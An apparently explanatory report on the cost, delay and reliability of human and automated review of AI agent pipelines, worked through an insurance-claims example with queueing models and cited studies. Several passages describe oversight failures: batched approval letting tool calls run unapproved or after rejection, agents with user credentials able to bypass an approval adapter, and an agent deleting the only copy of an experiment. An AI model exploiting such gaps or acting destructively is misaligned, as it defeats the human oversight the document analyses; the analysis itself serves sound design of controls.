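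| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI succeeds | Expected time with AI | Cheaper alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | By hand |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | By hand |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If each step goes to the worker or the AI, whichever needs fewer units for it, the job takes 35.4 units (25 + 6 + 4.4). If the AI does all three steps as a chain, the job takes 15.6 units (4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9)), even though people are better at two of the steps. The worker rejects about three of every four results, but each check takes her only 4 units.

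Nearly all the saving comes from step 1, which takes a person 25 units either to do or to check. In the chain nobody does either, and the AI's occasional failures at that step add only 0.8 units of extra checking. The AI also does step 2, although including it adds 10.4 units compared with 6 by hand, so that step 1 needs no separate check before the one at the end. If a person did step 2, someone would have to check step 1 first.

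An extra check can add little to the total. With the same figures, if the worker checks the output of step 2 and then the output of step 3, the job takes 16.7 units, 7% more than with a single check.

In the claims pipeline, the formula gives 5.2 minutes of checking per claim (4 / 0.77) when the five AI steps are checked once as a chain, and 21 minutes when each step is checked separately. If all steps are alike, checking time per step is lowest in a chain of −1/ln *p* steps. That is about 20 steps when each step is 95% reliable, though only 37% of attempts succeed at that length.

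### Why the order of steps matters

A chain has to consist of neighbouring steps, so the order of the steps can change how many units a job takes. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps like step 2 above and two easier ones. Each easier step takes 8 units by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. Alone, each of the four steps takes fewer units by hand than with AI. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 units. If the two easy steps are adjacent, one check covers both, which reduces their total from 16 units to 12.2 and the job's total to 24.2.

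To measure this, the paper defines a *fragmentation index*, the expected cost for an imaginary planner who knows in advance which steps the AI will get right on the first try. The planner checks each unbroken run of successes once, unless doing the run by hand is cheaper, and handles the remaining steps one by one. The index is lower when the steps that AI does reliably are next to each other. If all checks take equally long and no step is quicker by hand than a check, the index is between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest achievable cost.

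Chaining also makes the benefits of better AI uneven. In a two-step example, the firm uses AI only for the easier step until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.92. Above that level, the firm chains both steps, and each further improvement saves almost 30 times as much time as an equal improvement did below it.

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two sets of data. One was a US government database of more than 850 occupations, which lists each occupation's tasks but not their order, so they used a language model to supply the order. The other was a catalogue of 525 business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order. The researchers used data on conversations with Claude to identify which tasks people already do with AI.

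AI tasks tended to occur next to each other, in unbroken runs that averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were longer than when the tasks were randomly shuffled. In the occupations, a task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was too. The effect fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within occupation groups or among similar tasks. Business processes used AI for fewer of their AI-suitable steps when those steps were more scattered, but the researchers found no such effect in the occupations.

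They attribute that null result to the less reliable ordering of the occupational tasks, which is plausible, but the business data have a weakness too. Each business step's AI label comes from the most similar occupational task, and neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so the matching could have produced some of the clustering. Most runs in both datasets were also only one task long. Neither dataset records who checked what, so although the evidence supports the claim that AI use clusters, it doesn't show that one check at the end can replace several.

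### When the assumptions fail

The result of 15.6 units depends on several assumptions about checking and retries. Each row below changes one of them.

| Three-step chain | Expected time | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 15.6 | 0% |
| The check catches 80% of wrong results | 9.9 | 37% |
| The worker checks all three outputs in full | 127 | 0% |
| A retry starts from the faulty step | 14.0 | 0% |
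| AI succeeds at step 2 on 50% of attempts in half of the jobs and 10% in the rest | 28.1 | 0% |

An imperfect check makes the chain look cheaper because the worker doesn't retry the errors she misses, but more than a third of the accepted results are wrong. If each step were assigned to whoever is cheaper at it, the same worker would accept a wrong AI output only about 2% of the time. Long chains depend most on a perfect check. If a reviewer caught 80% of wrong results, about 26% of the accepted results from a 20-step chain would be wrong.

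Overestimating the AI's reliability can also make a reviewer check less and miss more errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave the drafting model's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used a single model, so it provides little evidence about human reviewers.

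The cost depends even more on the assumption that checking effort stays fixed. The three-step chain takes less than the mixed arrangement's 35.4 units only if one check of its output takes less than 9.1 units, and the paper assumes 4. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain could take longer to check, but that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking took less time than handling the added step separately.

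*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the opposite extreme, in which human review effort grows in proportion to the size of the job whenever software cannot check the output. If that were true of claims, chaining would save no checking time. In a more realistic intermediate case, where a review takes three minutes plus one minute for each step it covers, the best chain has about six steps rather than 20.

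In Lijo's model of checking as a search, which also has diminishing returns to effort, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate. If four minutes is right for one claims step, the model suggests just under eight minutes for a five-step chain. That would leave 1% of claims wrong, the same as for a single step.

But this assumes that an error is as easy to find among five outputs as in one. If the search takes five times as long, the handler needs about 19 minutes to get 95% of claims right, almost as long as five separate reviews. Limiting her total time would make each check less thorough, a trade-off that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also models. In its example, with nine times as much effort, the longest review that met the required guarantees increased only from four rounds to ten.

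A failed chain can often resume from a saved point instead of starting over. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, can do this without redoing completed work, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026). If the worker can tell which step failed, the expected number of checks for *n* steps, each with probability *p* of success, falls from 1/*p*ⁿ to 1 + *n*(1/*p* − 1). For 20 steps at 95%, that is 2.1 checks instead of 2.8, and the gap widens rapidly as chains get longer.

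Restarting can also make success less likely. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that returns an agent and its files to an earlier point of its choice. On a set of command-line tasks, agents succeeded 83.1% of the time with this system, 78.7% when they continued from where they were, and 70.8% when they restarted with notes on their earlier attempts. In one case, restarting discarded finished repairs each time, and none of 26 attempts met all the requirements.

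On a second set of tasks, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the failed attempt stayed in the agent's conversation, and to 51.2% when the agent received no summary of it. These results support the earlier suggestion to send back a reviewer's note without the rejected draft. However, the system can restore only files.

The theory also assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's data on repeated runs do not support this. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran 656 combinations of task, model and method three times each. All three runs ended the same way in 74.7% of the combinations, compared with the 28% expected if every run independently had a 60% chance of success. The jobs that are hardest for the AI take most of the checking time. In the last row of the table, the AI's average success rate at step 2 is still 30%, but the expected time nearly doubles.

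### A cheap screen before an expensive reviewer

Instead of checking less often, an insurer can have software screen every output and escalate only the doubtful ones. Like any reviewer, the screen flags a share *ρ* = (1 − *p*)·*d* + *p*·*f* of the outputs, where *d* and *f* are now its own detection and false-alarm rates. If it costs *C*ₛ per output and the human reviewer costs *C*ᵣ, the expected cost per output is

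*C*ₛ + *ρ*·*C*ᵣ.

The screen saves money if *C*ₛ is less than (1 − *ρ*)·*C*ᵣ, but a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of all outputs are errors that it misses.

In the *Jev-LiteMAS* experiments, Wang, Lou and colleagues used this arrangement with Jev, a commercial model that picks from given options instead of writing text. Jev checked the agents' intermediate work, and a full language model re-examined whatever Jev flagged. The researchers planted errors in 150 mathematics tasks and 150 programming tasks. Jev flagged 143 of the mathematics tasks and 137 of the programming tasks, almost as many as a full language model that checked everything (145 and 138). It also flagged 4% and 7% of the error-free tasks. A small general-purpose model raised fewer false alarms but caught only 61% and 45% of the errors.

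With the rates from the programming tasks, a screen after each step of the claims pipeline would send about 11% of outputs to the handler for review. If screening costs one cent per output and the handler catches 80% of the errors sent to her, a claim would cost about $2.75 including rework, roughly half as much as with the four-minute end review. However, 93% of claims would end up correct instead of 95%, and about three in five of the outputs she reviewed would be false alarms.

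The result depends on the screen catching real errors as reliably as planted ones. If it caught only 60% of real errors, the cost would fall to about $2.30 but the success probability would drop to 88%, so comparing screens on cost alone would favour the worse one.

When the expensive reviewer is another AI model, the savings are smaller. On clean tasks, the two-stage arrangement used 24% to 29% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine a model's price, than having the full model judge everything. On tasks with planted errors, it used 15% to 22% fewer. Accuracy differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The agents' own work, which screening cannot reduce, used most of the tokens. In three existing multi-agent systems, choosing the next agent and reviewing the work used a combined 32% to 44% of tokens.

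A screen also needs information that separates doubtful outputs from safe ones. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools for regulated firms, found that people had to review all of a tool's output if it did not indicate its confidence. Requiring citations and a stated confidence reduced this to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Also having the tool verify its own work reduced review only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and exceeded the error limit.

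### Automatic checks at every step

AI reviewers are cheap compared with people, but their cost adds up when an agent takes dozens of actions. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost on 500 software-repair tasks with two models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the paper's main checking method, the agent proposes three actions and a verifier picks one before the agent acts, so the cost includes generating the alternatives as well as judging them.

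| Checking | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: cost | DeepSeek: tasks solved | DeepSeek: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Every step, by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Three complete runs, model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Selected steps, by a small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

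Checking every step cost two to four times as much as no checking and barely changed the number of tasks solved. It did help the agents choose more direct routes, which shortened their runs by up to 17% with MiniMax and 19% with DeepSeek. To see whether shorter runs could pay for the checks, Zou and colleagues calculated the cost as

(1 − *z*) × {*x*[1 + *αc*(*n* − 1)] + *y*[1 + *c*(*n* − 1)] + *c*(*x* + *βy*)},

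plus the cost of deciding which steps to check. Here *x* and *y* are the costs of the text the model reads and writes in an ordinary run, *n* is the number of proposed actions, and *c* is the share of steps checked. The run becomes shorter by a fraction *z*. The factor *α* is the discount price for rereading the same text, and *β* is the verifier's writing cost relative to the agent's.

Suppose reading costs four times as much as writing in an ordinary run, rereading costs a fifth of the normal price, *β* is 2 and the agent proposes three actions. Checking every step then costs 2.9 times as much as an ordinary run of the same length. Runs would have to become 66% shorter to offset the extra cost, or 42% shorter if the verifier were free. If only 5% of steps were checked, runs would have to become 9% shorter, or 3% shorter with a free verifier.

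The selective version has a small model score each proposed action and requests alternatives only when the score is low, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps. The gain of about 1.7 percentage points on each model is modest, and on MiniMax it is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zou and colleagues also chose MiniMax's threshold using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result. They counted the small model as free, although it has to read and score every proposed action.

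The choice of steps to check mattered more than the number checked. In a pilot with MiniMax, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the baseline cost when the verifier checked only in the closing stage of a task, on 4% of steps. When the verifier checked every fifth step, the agent solved 75.0% at a higher cost. Each figure comes from a single run of the 500 tasks, so the difference could be partly chance. Telling the agent about the verifier and asking it for varied proposals clearly reduced the success rate, to about 70%.

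Tripling computing costs would be serious for a company whose agents write software with little human review. In the claims pipeline, it would raise the cost of a run from 10 cents to 30 cents, and the extra 20 cents is the same as the cost of 12 seconds of the handler's time.

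## How review changes running time

A four-minute review can delay a claim by hours if the handler has other claims to finish first. The wait doesn't add to the labour cost, but for claims that need review, the handler's availability largely determines when the customer gets an answer.

Many jobs can tolerate some delay. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed agents were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 systems in their interviews had to respond in real time. Most of the others worked in the background on tasks that had taken people far longer. But a job can wait hours or days in a queue for human review, and fewer jobs can tolerate that much delay.

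### Waiting for a reviewer

*Utilisation* is the share of reviewers' time that work takes up. It is usually written ρ, which here does not mean the correlation between reviewers' misses. If 12 claims an hour reach one handler and each review takes four minutes, she is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, so ρ is 0.8.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, claims that arrive at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The average wait before a review starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review, where ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy.

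| Claims per hour | Utilisation | Wait, in review lengths | Wait | Running time with one end review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 1 | 4 min | 10.5 min |
| 12 | 80% | 4 | 16 min | 22.5 min |
| 14.25 | 95% | 19 | 76 min | 82.5 min |

Claims wait even though the handler has free time overall, because they arrive unevenly and she can't save free minutes from a quiet spell for the next rush. Near full capacity, halving her free time roughly doubles the wait. At or above full capacity, the queue grows without limit.

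Reviewing all five steps takes 20 minutes of a handler's time per claim, so a single handler could keep up with fewer than three claims an hour. If the insurer hires a separate handler for each step and each is busy 80% of the time, a claim waits five times and takes about 103 minutes in total, including 80 minutes of waiting.

### How faster drafts can lengthen the queue

*Queue & AI*, by Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo, uses a more general formula to compare a team that does its work by hand with a team that reviews AI drafts. The average wait before people start on a case is

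*W* = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*/*C*.

Here *m* is the average human time a case needs, including rework, and *C* is the hours of human attention the team supplies per hour. If λ cases arrive per hour, utilisation ρ is λ*m*/*C*. The variability *c*² is the variance of the human time divided by the square of its average. If the times are exponentially distributed, *c*² is 1, which gives the simplest queue again. If every case takes the same time, *c*² is zero and the wait is half as long as with exponential times.

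In the paper's main example, a case takes an hour by hand, with little variation (*c*² = 0.10). With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft. In 15% of cases, an error gets past the reviewer and the case needs rework, which takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The average human time per case falls to 0.85 hours, but *c*² rises to 1.25. The table applies the formula to a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour.

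| Cases per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, with AI | Wait plus handling, by hand | Wait plus handling, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 min | 12 min | 68 min | 63 min |
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min | 93 min | 93 min |
| 0.76 | 105 min | 105 min | 165 min | 156 min |
| 0.9 | 297 min | 187 min | 357 min | 238 min |

Below about 0.76 cases an hour, AI saves time on the average case but lengthens the wait, because long rework jobs hold up everyone behind them. Above that rate, the team working by hand is so close to capacity that the time AI saves matters more than the added variability.

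The paper compares only waiting times, which overstates the problem in this example. When handling time is included, the AI route is slower only at rates between about 0.48 and 0.67 cases an hour, and by little more than a minute.

The damage can be much greater when reviews are short and rework is long. Suppose six claims an hour reach a handler who reviews each in exactly four minutes. She is busy 40% of the time, and the average wait is just over a minute. If one claim in twenty comes back as a complaint that takes her another hour, she is busy 70% of the time and the average wait rises to 37 minutes. More careful reviews can shorten the wait, even if they keep her slightly busier. If she spent six minutes on each review and that reduced complaints to one claim in fifty, she would be busy 72% of the time, but the average wait would fall to 22 minutes.

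AI can also rescue a team that has too much work. At 1.1 cases an hour, the team in the paper's example could never keep up by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the queue becomes stable once the share of cases that go through AI exceeds

(λτ_H − *C*) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A)),

where τ_H and τ_A are the average human times per case by hand and with AI. Here that share is 61%. The condition helps only if τ_A really is smaller than τ_H, and a firm that leaves complaints out of its time records will underestimate τ_A.

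### Why busy reviewers check less

The model also covers how a reviewer should divide her time among drafts. Suppose a quick look tells her that a draft contains an error with probability π. If she then reviews it for a time *r*, the chance that an error remains is π·e^(−κ*r*), where κ measures how quickly she finds errors. An escaped error costs *K*. Each minute of her time costs θ, which includes the delay to every case behind this one. She should choose *r* to minimise

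θ*r* + *K*π·e^(−κ*r*).

One more minute costs θ and lowers the expected loss by κ*K*π·e^(−κ*r*), so she should continue until the two are equal. If even the first minute costs more than it saves, she should not start. She therefore reviews a draft only if

π > θ/(κ*K*),

and spends ln(κ*K*π/θ)/κ minutes on it. Every draft she reviews ends up with the same remaining risk, θ/(κ*K*), however risky it was at first.

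A claims handler who catches 80% of errors in four minutes has a κ of about 0.4 per minute. Suppose an escaped error costs the insurer $100. With no queue, a minute of her time costs only her pay of $1, so the threshold is 2.5%. A claim with a 23% risk of error, the average for an unreviewed claim, gets five and a half minutes of review. If a long queue raises the cost of a minute to $5, the threshold rises to 12.4% and the same claim gets a minute and a half.

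A higher share of risky drafts can raise θ even when cases arrive at the same rate, because risky drafts need more review and cause more rework. In one of the paper's examples, such a shift raises utilisation from 50% to 62%, triples the cost of a reviewer's minute, and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. The reviewer would previously have examined a draft with a 25% risk, but now lets it through unread. The problem gets worse if the number of cases also rises, as when a storm brings an insurer more claims and more unusual ones. In the model, the reviewer is responding rationally to the queue, although the behaviour may look like automation bias.

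In two other models, the best threshold also depends on the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either gives an AI's answer or sends the question to an expert. The best rule compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the loss from adding one more case to the expert's queue. In the paper's tests, ignoring the queue did no harm when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it made results worse when they were slower.

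Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise the fixed thresholds that social media platforms use to choose posts for human review. A fixed threshold overloads reviewers in busy periods. It also leaves them idle in quiet periods while the software decides doubtful posts alone. Their rule weighs the expected harm of leaving a post to the software against the number of similar posts already waiting.

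An insurer could instead protect the quality of each review and let the queue grow. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a limit on reviewers' total time, such as 100 hours a week, with cases taken in order of arrival, so reviewers never have to rush to finish a week's intake. But the queue stays under control only if the average work arriving is below the limit, so with a permanent shortage of reviewers, delays would keep growing.

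Bartolucci and Vivo did not test their predictions on workplace data. They treat the team as a single reviewer and assume that work arrives at random. Real work often arrives in bursts, which lengthen waits. To test the model, an insurer would have to record all the time people spend on each claim and link later complaints to that claim. The variability of that time would be the hardest to estimate because it depends on rare, long cases.

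Testing the checking rule would also require a risk score for each claim and the queue length at the time of review. The rule predicts that handlers spend less time on claims with the same score when more claims are waiting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording approval times, edits and rejections because, if approvals become a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

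### Evidence from software teams

The best field evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

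A reviewer who was already using more than half of her review time could not have handled twice the load without changing how she worked. The company mostly responded by using less human review and more automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
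| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Overall running time fell again because more changes skipped the slow review queue. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to merging, and that threshold then fell. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the same threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

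He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for their first human review and then took about 20% longer to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. These times include waiting for replies, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

These results fit the prediction that busy reviewers check less, but other factors may have contributed. The company also chose to install AI reviewers and automatic approval, and the study did not record how risky each change looked to its reviewer. The rework that the queueing model predicts did not clearly appear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, though this measure misses many defects, including any that take longer to surface.

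Public software projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group of contributors, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This group already received less review than others in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

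In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the software executive apenwarr (2026) argues from experience that waiting takes up most of the time in any process with approvals. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes about five hours to get through a colleague's review. If an architecture team has to approve a design first, the fix takes about a week. AI that writes the fix in three minutes therefore saves less than a tenth of the total time.

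Apenwarr knows of no theoretical basis for the tenfold rule of thumb, but the simplest queueing model provides a partial one. In that model, when reviewers are busy 90% of the time, waiting and review together take ten times as long as the review alone. If reviewing the fix took as long as writing it, the total would be the five hours in the example. Reviewing usually takes less time than writing, so much of the delay probably comes from reviewers putting other work first.

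### Shortening the wait

Letting reviewers share a queue may be the cheapest way to reduce waiting. Suppose five claims handlers are each 80% busy with four-minute reviews. The average wait is 16 minutes if each handler has a separate queue, but about two minutes if the next free handler takes the next claim, because no claim waits while another handler is idle. A shared queue requires every handler to be able to review every step.

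When an output needs two reviews, they can take place in parallel. If two different reviewers are each busy 80% of the time, two reviews in a row take an average of 40 minutes including waits, while two at once take about 30. The second reviewer also can't see the first one's verdict, which helps keep the checks independent. However, the second reviewer's time is wasted if the first rejects the output.

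*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent work on other tasks while one action awaits approval. That action still has to wait, but the delay doesn't hold up the agent's other work.

*Batching* means reviewing several outputs in one sitting. If the handler spends one of the four minutes per claim opening the system, reviewing five claims together takes 16 minutes instead of 20. But the first claim in each batch has to wait for the other four to arrive. Under a standard approximation, batching raises the average time from arrival to decision from 20 minutes to about 25 at 12 claims an hour, but cuts it from 80 minutes to about 28 at 14.25 claims an hour. Batching therefore helps mainly when reviewers are close to capacity.

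Batching reviews can also let tool calls run without approval. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested LangChain's batched review, which asks a person about several tool calls together and records a rejection as a message. Normally, the software then withholds the rejected call. But some add-ons can send a call straight to the part of the program that runs tools, and batched review failed in four of six workflows that did this. In three, the call ran before anyone had been asked, and in the fourth it ran after a person had rejected it. Reviewing each call at the moment it ran worked in all nine workflows tested.

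A pipeline can also *reuse an earlier decision* when the same case comes up again. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed 271,035 records of past decisions to see how often this would work. Their system reuses a decision only if the new case exactly matches the old one once details such as formatting are standardised, the policy is the same, and the original reviewer still has authority to decide. The replay could not test the last condition because the public records did not contain reviewers' credentials.

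Reuse would have avoided 0.9% of reviews for AI-written code changes, 16.8% for translations and 72.0% for writing suggestions. Even small reductions can shorten waits in a crowded queue. If reviewers are busy 95% of the time and each review takes four minutes, 0.9% fewer reviews would cut the average wait from 76 minutes to 64, and 16.8% fewer would cut it to 15.

But the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision in about a third of the avoided translation reviews and 38% of the avoided reviews of writing suggestions. Although some of those differences may be matters of taste, they suggest that the matching left out details reviewers cared about. Two insurance claims rarely match exactly, so an insurer would probably gain more by reusing rulings on what a policy clause means than by reusing whole decisions.

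### Continuing while a review is pending

A pipeline can also start the next step before a reviewer has finished checking the previous one. If the reviewer changes the output, the system discards everything that depended on it and runs those steps again; otherwise, it keeps the later work. Computer engineers call this *speculative execution with rollback*. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses it with AI reviewers, where it cut the time to a verified result by up to 48.7%.

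Suppose a review takes a time *V*, including the wait, the later steps take *D*, and the reviewer accepts the output with probability *a*. Waiting for the review takes *V* + *D*. Running ahead takes only the longer of the two if the output passes and *V* + *D* if it fails, so the expected time is

*V* + *D* − *a* × (the smaller of *V* and *D*).

In the claims pipeline, reviewing the first step takes 20 minutes, including the wait, and the other four steps take two minutes in total. With a 96% chance that the reviewer accepts the first step's output, running ahead with the other steps during the review cuts the average running time from 22 minutes to about 20. The saving cannot exceed the shorter of the two times, so running ahead saves little when there is only one human review.

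Running ahead helps far more when every step has a review, because the waits overlap. Let each of *n* steps take a time *t*. Any rejection before the last step forces the later steps to go through another round of review, which adds *V*. The expected time is

*nt* + *V* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*)].

For five steps of half a minute each, with every review taking 20 minutes, this gives a running time of about 26 minutes instead of 103. But each rejection also wastes the reviews of the later steps, which adds an average of 0.4 reviews, or $1.60, per claim. If spread evenly, the extra reviews would raise the handlers' utilisation from 80% to 86%, which would lengthen the queue and raise the running time to about 37 minutes.

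The gain from working ahead depends on how often outputs pass. *SpecHop* (2026) analyses agents that search for information in several rounds and can work up to *k* steps ahead. If each step passes with probability *p*, the agents settle an average of (1 − *p*ᵏ)/(1 − *p*) steps per round of waiting. With *k* = 5, the average is 4.6 steps when 96% pass and 1.9 when half do. Ro and colleagues limit how far their system runs ahead by starting only the steps that can finish before the review does, and they let users set a limit on the computing that a rollback would waste.

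Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, compares the expected gain and loss in money:

*P* × (value of the time saved) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of the discarded work),

where *P* is the chance that the work will be usable. Running the four remaining claims steps costs 8 cents, so with *P* at 96% and two minutes saved, it is worthwhile if a minute is worth more than about a sixth of a cent. In Fareed's standard setting, the expected gain must also exceed a threshold that depends on how much the operator cares about speed.

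### Approvals for irreversible actions

The expected-value calculation breaks down when a step does something that a rollback can't undo, such as paying the customer $3,900 while someone is still checking the invoice. The formula counts only the wasted computing. Fareed therefore rules out running ahead with such steps, however favourable the numbers look, and allows it in three cases:

- The step has no outside effect, such as drafting a letter that nobody has sent.
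- Repeating the step replaces the first result, such as writing the payout to a claim record under the same claim number.
- The system holds back the effect until the review has passed, such as a payment order that waits in a queue.

In the third case, a handler might approve a waiting payment order for $3,900 just before a colleague corrects the invoice total. The pipeline then produces a new order for $2,100, and a log entry of only "approved" does not show which order the handler saw.

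The guarded commits proposed by Bindschaedler and colleagues address this problem by treating approval as part of a transaction. An append-only ledger stores each decision together with the evidence the reviewer saw. Before the irreversible action, a separate program called a commit adapter checks that the run passed through the required approval, under the policy and ledger state fixed when the transaction began. It also checks that the item about to go out is identical to the one the reviewer approved or edited, and that any reused or automated decision meets the policy's conditions. If a check fails, the adapter blocks the action.

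This works only if the adapter alone holds the password or key for the action. Many coding agents run with their user's own credentials and so could bypass the adapter. The evidence for the design is also limited. Its checker correctly accepted or rejected all 999 artificial workflows the researchers built for it, but they have not compared the design with an approval system in actual use. The adapter can confirm only that the handler approved this particular payment order. If she overlooked the misread invoice, the wrong amount still goes out.

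## Observability and finding where an error began

If an auditor notices months later that the insurer paid $3,900 on a $2,400 invoice, someone has to find out which of the five steps went wrong. Whether they can depends on the pipeline's *observability*, or how much the run's records show about each step. Researchers can measure observability by giving people or models the records of failed runs and counting how often they correctly identify the step that went wrong.

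A review is a decision about an output, a log is a record, and an explanation is a model's account of its own work. A handler can reject a letter without recording what was wrong with it. A log with five timestamps and five entries reading "completed" is no help if it leaves out the invoice total. A model asked to explain the $3,900 may reply that it subtracted the deductible from the invoice total, which is true but doesn't help find the error, or it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. The extraction step's stored output, "$4,200", is better evidence because anyone can compare it with the invoice.

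### Why final results cannot reveal step error rates

The claims pipeline succeeds 77% of the time. Five steps that are each right 95% of the time would produce that rate, but so would four perfect steps and one that is right 77% of the time. The final results give only one equation, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ = 0.77, for five unknown rates. Measuring more claims would make the 0.77 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

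The two pipelines need different repairs. A $4 review of one step raises the success probability to 95% if that step causes all the failures, but only to 81% if all five steps are equally unreliable.

Tracing a few failed claims would distinguish one bad step from five equally unreliable ones. Every trace would lead to the same step in the first case, while in the second each step would be the source of the first error in about a fifth of the failures. Ten traces would almost certainly be enough, if the intermediate outputs still exist. Sometimes the wrong result helps locate the error. A payment order that names the plumber's account points to the last step, but a wrong amount could come from the extraction or the calculation.

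Runs that count as successes can also contain errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs of agents that write software, operate computers or analyse scientific data. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. Other runs were counted as successes despite serious damage. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

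### Three designs and what each one loses

The table compares three ways of building the claims pipeline.

| Design | Record of the $3,900 claim | Reviewers' cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, stored outputs, a review after each | Five outputs, five decisions | $20 | Money and time |
| All five steps in one AI call, one end review | Claim file, final letter and payment order, one decision | $4 | The intermediate outputs |
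| Separate steps, stored outputs, one end review | Five outputs, one decision | $4 | A decision on each step |

A single AI call can be more accurate than a pipeline. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, a single request beat a strict four-stage pipeline on three of four models. But a single call produces no separate extraction output to store. A builder can ask the model to list the invoice total, the clause and the amount alongside the letter, which would at least show the "$4,200". The model may still not have derived the payout from those figures, and nobody can correct the total and rerun only the later steps.

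Keeping the steps separate but reviewing only at the end preserves most of the observability at a lower cost. If the end reviewer catches 80% of errors, she finds an error in about 18% of claims. Tracing each of those errors for another four minutes would add about 75 cents per claim, averaged over all claims, while four more reviews would add $16 per claim. The single review saves nothing if merging the reviews makes her miss more errors. Diagnosis time also affects where checkpoints belong.

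This design is weak because nobody judges the intermediate outputs unless something looks wrong at the end. A stored "$4,200" looks like any other total until someone compares it with the invoice. In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) describe a workflow system that writes each outcome to a log that nobody can edit, so an auditor can replay the run exactly. They stress that being able to replay a run doesn't make it correct. An early prototype completed 97% of 8,728 runs at three clinical sites, but that figure includes any runs that finished with a wrong result.

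*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) trains a software checker for each agent on human assessments, so that people need to look only at the steps the checkers flag. In one example, an arithmetic problem, ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats three. An agent records that five are left, and the two agents after it return nothing. All three steps have failed, but a diagram of which step uses which output shows that the error began with the first subtraction.

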